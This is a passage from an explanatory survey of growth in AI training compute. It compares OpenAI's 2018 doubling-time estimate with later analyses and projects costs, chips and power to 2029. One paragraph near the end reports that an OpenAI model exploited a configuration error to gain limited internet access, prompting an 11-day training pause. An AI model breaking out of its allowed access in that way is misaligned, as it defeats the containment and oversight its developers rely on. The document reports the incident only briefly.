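OpenAI also divided the history into four periods according to the hardware available to researchers. Before 2012, they seldom trained on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most large results used one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 pfs-days. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100 GPUs and took 0.1 to 10 pfs-days, and adding more GPUs brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, much larger batches, architecture search, self-play guided by search, TPUs and faster connections between chips made it worthwhile to use far more chips at once, though OpenAI limited this claim to "at least for some applications". The largest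 runs on its chart therefore used methods that were unusually easy to spread over many chips, which was a reason to doubt that the rest of the field would increase its compute as quickly.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems, beginning with the perceptron, a very simple neural network from 1959. Until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. At that pace, a 300,000-fold increase would take 36 years.

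The older estimates are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, but errors in them have little effect on the doubling time because the period is so long. A tenfold error at one end of 53 years would change a two-year doubling time to 1.8 or 2.3 years. Over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the same error would change a 3.4-month doubling time to 2.8 or 4.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues later used 19 systems to estimate a similar doubling time for 1952 to 2010, 21.3 months with an interval of 17 to 29.

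### Did growth stop after 2017?

The 2018 trend did poorly in its first test on later data. Alex Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) adds estimates for newer systems to OpenAI's chart. The compute used by the largest run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required a training run with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

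The factor of 100 makes sense only if "the trend" means the fitted line and not the highest data point. In October 2017, the line through the twelve systems above was at about 150 pfs-days. Extending it to April 2021 with a doubling every 3.4 months gives about 200 times the compute of GPT-3. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1,800 pfs-days instead gives 2,600 times GPT-3's compute.

Whether growth stalled depends heavily on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's compute. Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of 53 months. OpenAI's figure of 1,800 pfs-days for AlphaGo Zero gives 31 months, and the estimate of 3,570 from the published game counts gives almost no growth. If only the updates count, AlphaGo Zero drops to 7.3 pfs-days and Google's translation system becomes the largest in the table. From that system to GPT-3, compute grew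 46-fold in 44 months, a doubling every 8 months. On all of these counts, growth was much slower than a doubling every 3.4 months.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues collected far more systems, which they called milestone models. They chose systems that had more than 1,000 citations, were historically important, made an important advance on earlier results or were deployed in a notable setting. They relied on judgement for models from 2020 onwards, because these were too new for citation counts to be informative. They also dropped a handful of systems that used very little compute for their time.

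| Group | Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| All | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| All | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1–3.5 |
| Large-scale | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |
| Large-scale | Late 2015 – Feb 2022 | 19 | 10.7 | 7.8–27.2 |

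Fitting the trend to twice as many systems from the period OpenAI studied gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the 2018 result was not an artefact of a small sample. The difference appears only when later years are included.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of the growth in training compute. The first is that compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. The second is that a group of very large projects from rich companies split off from the rest in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, while ordinary systems carried on as before. On this reading, OpenAI had mixed the two groups together. They prefer the second reading because a single trend doesn't extend past 2017, and because they think the large projects reflect a sharp change in funding.

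Their numbers cast doubt on the first reading. Compute for all systems together doubled every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, but only every 5.7 months over both periods combined. The combined growth can be slower than in either period because the lines fitted to the two periods don't meet. The first ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second begins at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A field-wide trend is unlikely to have fallen that far overnight, so it is more likely that a few enormous systems raised the end of the first line.

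The second reading also has problems. Separating the large-scale group only moves the slowdown into that group, whose doubling time goes from 3.0 to 8.7 months, with intervals that don't overlap. The group is also partly a product of the analysis. The researchers first picked its members by eye, then found a cut-off that reproduced their choice, 0.76 standard deviations above the average of systems from the same years. Lower cut-offs changed the doubling time only slightly, from about 10 to about 12 months, but the researchers wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction".

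### How a single outlier tilts the line

An outlier's effect on the slope depends on its date as well as its size. If a system's compute rises tenfold, the slope changes by (x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)², where x is the system's date and x̄ is the average date. In the twelve-system fit, AlphaGo Zero came 2.6 years after the average date and Σ(x − x̄)² is 33, so each factor of ten in its compute adds 0.08 to the slope. A similar outlier from early 2015, near the average date, would have raised the whole line while barely changing its slope.

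AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used about half as much compute, make growth look faster in samples that end in 2017 or 2018, because they are among the last systems. In samples that start around 2016, they are among the first and make growth look slower. This slowing effect is strongest in Lyzhov's comparison, which starts with AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record-setting systems, those with more compute than any before them. From 2016 to 2022, the doubling time was 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo systems and 7.5 months without them. (Their text gives a one-year doubling time with them included, which doesn't match their table.) Leaving the two out raised the share of the variation that the line explained from 66 to 93 per cent. It also raised the number of records from seven to nine, because several later models count as records only if AlphaGo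 Zero is ignored.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeats the test with data up to May 2024. It covers frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and allows the growth rate to change once. After the change, training compute grew 3.3-fold a year with the AlphaGo systems included and 4.2-fold without them.

Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion to test whether a bent line describes the data better than a straight one. The criterion rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and a lower score is better. The straight line scored 239 and the bent one 201. Without the AlphaGo systems, the scores were 222 and 202, and the bent line still scored better in all 1,000 resamples. Growth at the frontier therefore slowed sometime between late 2016 and mid-2019, and including the AlphaGo systems only made the slowdown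 look larger. For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI found no clear bend.

A possible explanation from Epoch AI is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Researchers could therefore scale up quickly until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP (116 pfs-days), beyond which they needed dedicated clusters. Language model compute similarly grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, nearly as fast as OpenAI's trend, because language models started far below the largest systems. Once they had caught up, around the time of GPT-3, growth among the top ten fell to fivefold a year. Growth rates measured during catch-up are therefore a poor guide to later growth.

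### Current rates and the rules behind them

The most recent figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend follows the top five models. The 90 per cent interval is four- to sixfold a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

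Epoch AI's headline growth rate for notable models of all kinds since 2010 is 4.4-fold a year. The regression table below the chart gives 4.7-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 5.2, based on 428 models. The headline figure is probably left over from an earlier version. The difference hardly matters, since the two rates imply doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months.

| Source | Selection rule | Period | Doubling time (months) |
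|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well known, large for its time, documented | 2012–2017 | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models | 2012–2022 | 5.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models far above the average of their time | 2015–2022 | 10.7 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 5.8 |
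| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2025 | 5.4 or 5.6 |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 |

Some of these differences come from the selection rule alone. When Epoch AI applied the 2022 study's cut-off to its own data from 2010 to 2024, it found that compute grew 3.7-fold a year, doubling every 6.4 months. The top-ten rule gave 5.3-fold growth a year on the same data, with a doubling time of 5.0 months. The number of models in the top group mattered much less, since any number between 5 and 20 gave growth of 5.2- to 5.4-fold a year.

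Training compute happens to grow at similar rates for notable models and frontier models, but the two trends describe different things. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2023 includes GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and PeptideBERT, a small biology model, at 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, a tenth of what AlexNet used in 2012. A trend fitted to such a list describes the average notable model, so predicting the size of the next record training run requires the frontier trend.

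A change in how compute is counted can also remove an outlier. The list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 7.5 pfs-days, without explanation. That is almost exactly the compute for its network updates and less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's figure. Anyone who fits a trend to the current list will therefore find no spike in 2017, and should not combine the result with older ones that include the spike.

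### How much rests on estimates

The most recent points on these charts are often the least certain. Epoch AI assigns a 90 per cent probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

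For some models without usable hardware details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the other model's score. This works only if that model was trained about as efficiently as the known ones. If its developer had found better training methods, the same score would have taken less compute than the curve implies, and the estimate would be too high. Using this method on many recent models from the leading companies could make compute appear to grow faster than it did.

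Independent errors do less harm because, although they scatter the points and widen the interval, in a large sample they push the slope up about as often as down. The random factors between ½ and 2 that Sevilla and colleagues used account only for independent errors, and that range is much too narrow for speculative entries. Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 illustrates how much an error in the latest point matters. Training compute grew from GPT-3's published 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 61 months, which is 10.6 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If Grok 4's true figure were three times higher, the doubling time would be 5.0 months, and if it were three times lower, 6.8 months. That range is more than twice as wide as the spread among Epoch AI's rates in the table, which run from 5.0 to 5.8 months, even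 though this calculation treats GPT-3's figure as exact.

### Extending the 2018 trend to 2025

A trend fitted in 2018 should be judged on systems that came out afterwards. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025 is about 93 months. With a doubling every 3.4 months, that is 27.3 doublings:

1,800 × 2^27.3 = about 3 × 10^11 pfs-days.

Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5.8 × 10^6 pfs-days, about 50,000 times less than the extrapolated trend. No plausible error in the estimate could account for that gap. Grok 4 used about 3,200 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is 11.7 doublings in 93 months, or one about every 8 months.

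A doubling time of eight months is slower than any of Epoch AI's fitted rates, mainly because the calculation begins at an outlier. AlphaGo Zero used 23 times as much compute as the next largest system in the twelve-system table, whereas the estimate for Grok 4 is only 2.4 times that for GPT-4.5. Part of the growth over the following eight years therefore only brought other systems up to AlphaGo Zero's level. If the calculation starts instead from the fitted line's value of 150 pfs-days in October 2017, compute doubled 15.2 times up to Grok 4, or once every 6.1 months. The forecast is then too high by a factor of about 4,000, which is still a clear failure.

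The uncertainty in the original data was a sign that the extrapolation could be far off. With a doubling every 5.5 months, the slow end of the interval for the twelve systems, the fitted line reaches 1.5 million pfs-days by July 2025. With a doubling every 2.4 months, the fast end, it reaches 10^15 pfs-days. Grok 4 falls near the bottom of that range, but a forecast that spans nine orders of magnitude is of little use for planning a budget.

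Epoch AI's later rate has held up better so far. In 2024 it checked growth of four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, a Google model. The projections were 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, and the two models' estimated training compute was 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Both models were already in the data used to fit the rate, so some agreement was to be expected. Extending the same calculation to July 2025 gives 3.8 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which was not in that data. But Grok 4 is only one model, and its estimate is uncertain.

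## Projecting how far training budgets can grow

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if developers get more chips, faster chips, longer runs or better utilization. Each has its own limits, so projecting them separately gives a better idea of when growth might slow than extending the past trend.

### Splitting growth into parts

Growth in compute splits into the same four factors as the hardware method:

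growth in training compute = growth in number of chips × growth in speed per chip × growth in length of run × change in utilization.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to three of these for models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest.

| Part | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
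| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

Because the three parts multiply, each part's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For the number of chips, ln 1.69 is 0.52 and the sum is 1.29, so the share is 40 per cent.

The three rates multiply to 3.65, but training compute for these models grew 4.17-fold a year. Utilization also rose about 1.1-fold a year, which lifts the product to 4.0, though only 22 models had a utilization figure. The rest of the gap comes from missing data. Developers may publish the number of chips but not the length of the run, so each trend rests on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

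The growth in compute between individual runs can be split the same way. GPT-3 ran on V100 chips and needed about 2.8 million chip-hours at an estimated utilization of 25 per cent. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours on H100s, which are 7.9 times as fast, at an implied utilization of 57 per cent. Grok 4 therefore used 88 times the chip-hours of GPT-3, at 7.9 times the chip speed and 2.3 times the utilization, for 1,600 times the compute. Spread over 61 months, chip-hours grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, chip speed by 1.5 and utilization by 1.2, which multiply to 4.3. Grok 4's utilization figure is doubtful, for the reasons given in the section on undisclosed runs, so the growth rate for utilization is doubtful too.

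Explaining the current growth rate of fivefold a year requires more recent inputs. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre, which combines the number of chips with their speed, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying this by the annual growth in run length (1.4-fold) and utilization (1.1-fold) gives 5.1-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, since the data-centre record covers about two years and the fivefold trend more than five. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* found that the leading clusters had grown only 2.5-fold a year over a longer period, and the same calculation with that figure gives 3.9-fold.

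### How long people expected the 2018 trend to last

In 2018 OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years". It estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies already owned large fleets of chips for serving users that they could repurpose for training. OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but it said the absolute limits were far away.

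Hardware spending on a single training run would have to grow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, to go from $5 million to the world's entire hardware budget of $1 trillion. At one doubling every 3.4 months and constant prices, that would take five years.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend would continue for five years using only proven hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, quotes this prediction and calls it bold. The prediction was wrong by a wide margin. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to June 2023 gives 1.9 billion pfs-days, while GPT-4, released that March, took an estimated 243,000.

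Carey's argument depends on three numbers: the cost of the largest run, how fast that cost grows, and the most anyone would pay. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preparatory runs. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that costs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the ceiling for companies at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. His ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project took.

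The time to reach a spending ceiling is the number of tenfold increases needed multiplied by the years each one takes. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, which Carey converted into 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government's ceiling was 5 to 6 years away. New hardware that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years, so his overall range was 3.5 to 10 years.

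The calculation contains a small error that does not change the conclusion. Carey found that a tenfold increase in compute takes 0.97 years, but then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and companies reach their ceiling after 3.5 to 4.2 years.

Carey's argument held up as an upper bound, and he had warned that the trend might stop sooner. The trend ended for reasons other than a lack of money. Growth slowed when the largest runs cost a small fraction of $20 billion, and even Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million, cost about a fortieth of that. His ceiling for companies was also too low as a measure of what they would spend on AI. Brockman has since testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

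In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) compared the trend with larger budgets. They priced compute at $450 per pfs-day, a deliberately low figure that assumes renting Google's TPUs and running them at full advertised speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would use just over a million pfs-days and cost more than $450 million.

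| What the trend's largest run would cost as much as | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The US economy | One year's GDP | June 2026 |

Falling compute prices would only slightly delay the date when the cost of the largest training run passes US GDP. If prices halved every four years, that date would be November 2026, and if they halved every two years, it would be May 2027. Each halving in price offsets only one doubling of compute, which took 3.4 months on the trend.

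Lohn and Musser also checked whether enough chips would exist. They assumed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, that each lasted three years and that each sustained 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s. All of these chips together, running for three years, could perform

105 × 10^6 × 1.63 × 10^14 × 3 × 365 × 86,400 = 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, or 19 billion pfs-days.

The trend reached that level in December 2025. It was so steep that even ten times as many chips would have moved the date by only a year.

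The estimate of 35 million chips was probably far too high. It assumed that data centres received the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost much more than gaming cards. Yet the total speed it implied, 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s, was close to the combined peak of 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. There were fewer chips than Lohn and Musser assumed, but each was much faster.

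Their main prediction, that the trend would break within two to three years if it hadn't already, was correct. Their trend line projected 20,000 pfs-days for GPT-3, which took about 3,600, so the trend had already broken before they wrote. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported slower growth too. By June 2026, when the trend would have put the cost of the largest run above US GDP, the largest known run was still Grok 4, which cost about as much as the trend projected for a model at the end of 2021.

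They were too pessimistic about later growth. They called data traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when a large run used 4,480 GPUs. Three years later, GPT-4.5 used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000. Prices also fell faster than in any of their scenarios. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, or about $1,260 per pfs-day, and Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $84 per pfs-day, so the price fell 1.7-fold a year. If Grok 4's true utilization was only 30 per cent, the price still fell 1.5-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold in their fastest scenario.

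### Cost and run length

Training costs are now rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, which is close to the growth in training compute. Bigger budgets therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth, measured in logarithms, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

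If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, they will reach Carey's $20 billion in mid-2028 and his $200 billion in the spring of 2030. Neither figure is an absolute limit, but companies would need enough revenue or outside funding to justify spending that much on one model.

Price-performance improves in steps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the 1.49 figure depends on which chip generations the period includes. Cheaper chips also don't always make rental cheaper. In 2026, the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 per cent because demand exceeded supply, which Lohn and Musser had warned could happen.

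The length of a run is easier to bound. A developer that wants the best possible model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is largest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses improvements of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Training for longer than that gives a worse model than waiting and starting later.

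The largest language models' training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach the ceiling on run length around May 2027, but its 90 per cent interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, and the interval for the ceiling itself is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The fastest developers may therefore have reached it already. Once runs stop lengthening, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold unless developers add chips faster. They might do this partly by adding newly bought chips during a run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort.

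### World chip supply and the share one developer can use

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, runs lengthen 1.4-fold and utilization rises 1.1-fold, the compute used in the largest run can grow 3.9-fold a year while taking a constant share of the stock. For compute to grow fivefold a year, that share has to rise by 30 per cent a year, or by 80 per cent a year once runs stop lengthening.

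The largest training runs can at first grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in early 2025, so training Grok 4 probably used around 2 per cent of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of operating AI compute for all purposes, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller developers and many other users.

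OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and whose share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

Beyond that point, the leading developers can't increase their compute much faster than chip production grows. Even with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, and concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

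*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that pace, it would take 20 to 25 years to match the scaling that took place in about six years after ChatGPT's release. The slowdown could be less severe, because chips would still improve and constant spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years.

### Power and capital spending in 2026

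Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity doubled every seven months, so computation per watt must have improved about 1.4-fold a year. The largest sites now approach a gigawatt, and companies need about two years to build a site that size.

Large sites take so long to build that the largest ones of early 2028 are already visible. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known in November 2026, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would double every 11 months instead of every seven, although companies could still announce something larger.

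Suppose Meta used all of Hyperion for a single run of 8.6 months from January 2028. At 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the run would take

3.7 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 6,280 × 3,600 = 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

At the higher throughput that Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies, the result is 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is growth of 3.4- to 4.1-fold a year since Grok 4. Sustaining fivefold growth a year until then would take more than one site of this size.

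Funding is also getting tighter. Worldwide capital spending on AI was heading for an annual rate of about $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then need savings, borrowing or investors to fund any further growth in spending.

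Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

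Growth in chip supply isn't guaranteed either. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending has to grow by 68 per cent a year. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Two more years of 68 per cent growth would raise that spending from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.8 trillion in 2028.

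### Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
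|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The study expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but the study assumed chips four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic that doubles the efficiency again, and a run three times as long. Together these assumptions reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or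 6 gigawatts.

To see whether one company could get that much power, the study projected that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which 30 would be available for AI. It assumed that the largest company would get a third of the AI power and could use 80 per cent of its share for one run, which gives 8 gigawatts spread over several sites.

The range for data is so wide because developers usually increase a model's size along with its training data. Compute then grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 3,000-fold range in FLOP.

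Latency limits how large a training run can get, even with more chips. Each training step has to pass data through the network's layers in order, which takes a minimum amount of time. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens help less and less. A very large run therefore needs many sequential steps, and only a limited number fit into a few months.

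So far, power has grown faster than the study required. If the largest site keeps doubling its power every ten months from about a gigawatt in late 2026, it will reach 5 gigawatts in late 2028. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, again found continued growth to 2030 feasible. According to that study, the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend are a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research.

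Developers can also stop training for safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. When compute grows fivefold a year, an 11-day delay reduces the compute used by a given date's largest run by about 5 per cent, too little to show up on a trend line. A six-month pause would reduce it by a factor of 2.2. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and hadn't verified the company's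 repairs, so OpenAI may pause training again.

### Three projections to the end of 2029

The projections below start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and run for 54 months. For growth of r-fold a year, the result is

5 × 10^26 × r^4.5,

and for the 2018 rate it is 5 × 10^26 × 2^(54/3.4).

The projected costs start at $490 million and rise in proportion to compute, but better chips cut the cost of a given amount of compute 1.49-fold a year, or 6.0-fold over the period. The number of chips is calculated for an assumed run of 8.6 months, with the same throughput per H100-equivalent as in Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate. That throughput is plausible only with 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, the long-run rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study, that falls to 0.5 kilowatts by the spring of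 2029.

Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will add 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 208 million in 2028, bringing the world's stock to about 345 million. This total doesn't subtract chips that wear out or haven't yet been installed.

| | 3× a year | 5× a year | 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
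| Growth from Grok 4 | 140× | 1,400× | 60,000× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^31 |
| In pfs-days | 810 million | 8.1 billion | 350 billion |
| Cost | $11 billion | $110 billion | $4.9 trillion |
| H100-equivalents needed | 5.5 million | 55 million | 2.4 billion |
| Compared with the world's stock | 1.6% | 16% | 7 times the stock |
| Power | 2.7 GW | 27 GW | 1,200 GW |

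Threefold annual growth stays within all the limits. The cost is less than the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and the power is within the range for a single campus. The run would need about one and a half times the capacity planned for Hyperion.

With fivefold annual growth, the run would be 3.5 times as large as the largest that Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. It would need more power than one campus could supply, so the developer would have to link many sites, about 15 if each had Hyperion's planned capacity. The power and chips required are still within the study's upper limits. But a single run would use 16 per cent of the world's AI chips, a slightly larger share than OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025.

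The budget is the harder problem. If research compute continues to cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, a $110 billion run implies research spending of $440 billion to $1.1 trillion. To avoid this, developers would have to spend a much larger part of their research budget on the final run. The chip supply also depends on capital spending of $2.8 trillion in 2028. If spending stays at its 2026 level, the chip stock at the end of 2028 would be about 177 million, and the run would need 31 per cent of it.

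The 2018 rate is impossible under any of these assumptions. The run would need seven times as many chips as exist and about as much power as all US power stations can generate. It would cost $4.9 trillion, about 15 per cent of US GDP, and that figure assumes prices keep falling even while demand far exceeds supply. If prices did not fall, the run would cost almost $30 trillion.

These figures are sensitive to throughput. At 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak, a run needs 1.9 times the chips, power and money. The threefold projection would still be feasible, at about $22 billion and 5 gigawatts. The fivefold projection would need more than 50 gigawatts, which is above the highest figure in Epoch AI's range for 2030.

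An 8.6-month run that ends in December 2029 has to start that April. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites for the fivefold projection would have to be under construction by the spring of 2027. They would then be visible in satellite images and building permits.

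## What more compute says about capability

For fast growth in training compute to mean that much more capable systems are near, more compute must make systems better, and developers must still be able to add enough of it to make a large difference. Budgets, chips and power limit how much they can add. In 2018, people used the same data to reach opposite conclusions about what the extra compute would achieve.

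### Two readings of the 2018 trend

OpenAI wrote that, at least in many current domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". It acknowledged that past growth in compute couldn't show how long the growth would continue or what would happen while it did. But it argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing safety and misuse.

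Ben Garfinkel quotes stronger claims in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts that he revised in February 2019. OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities", and Greg Brockman had used it to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

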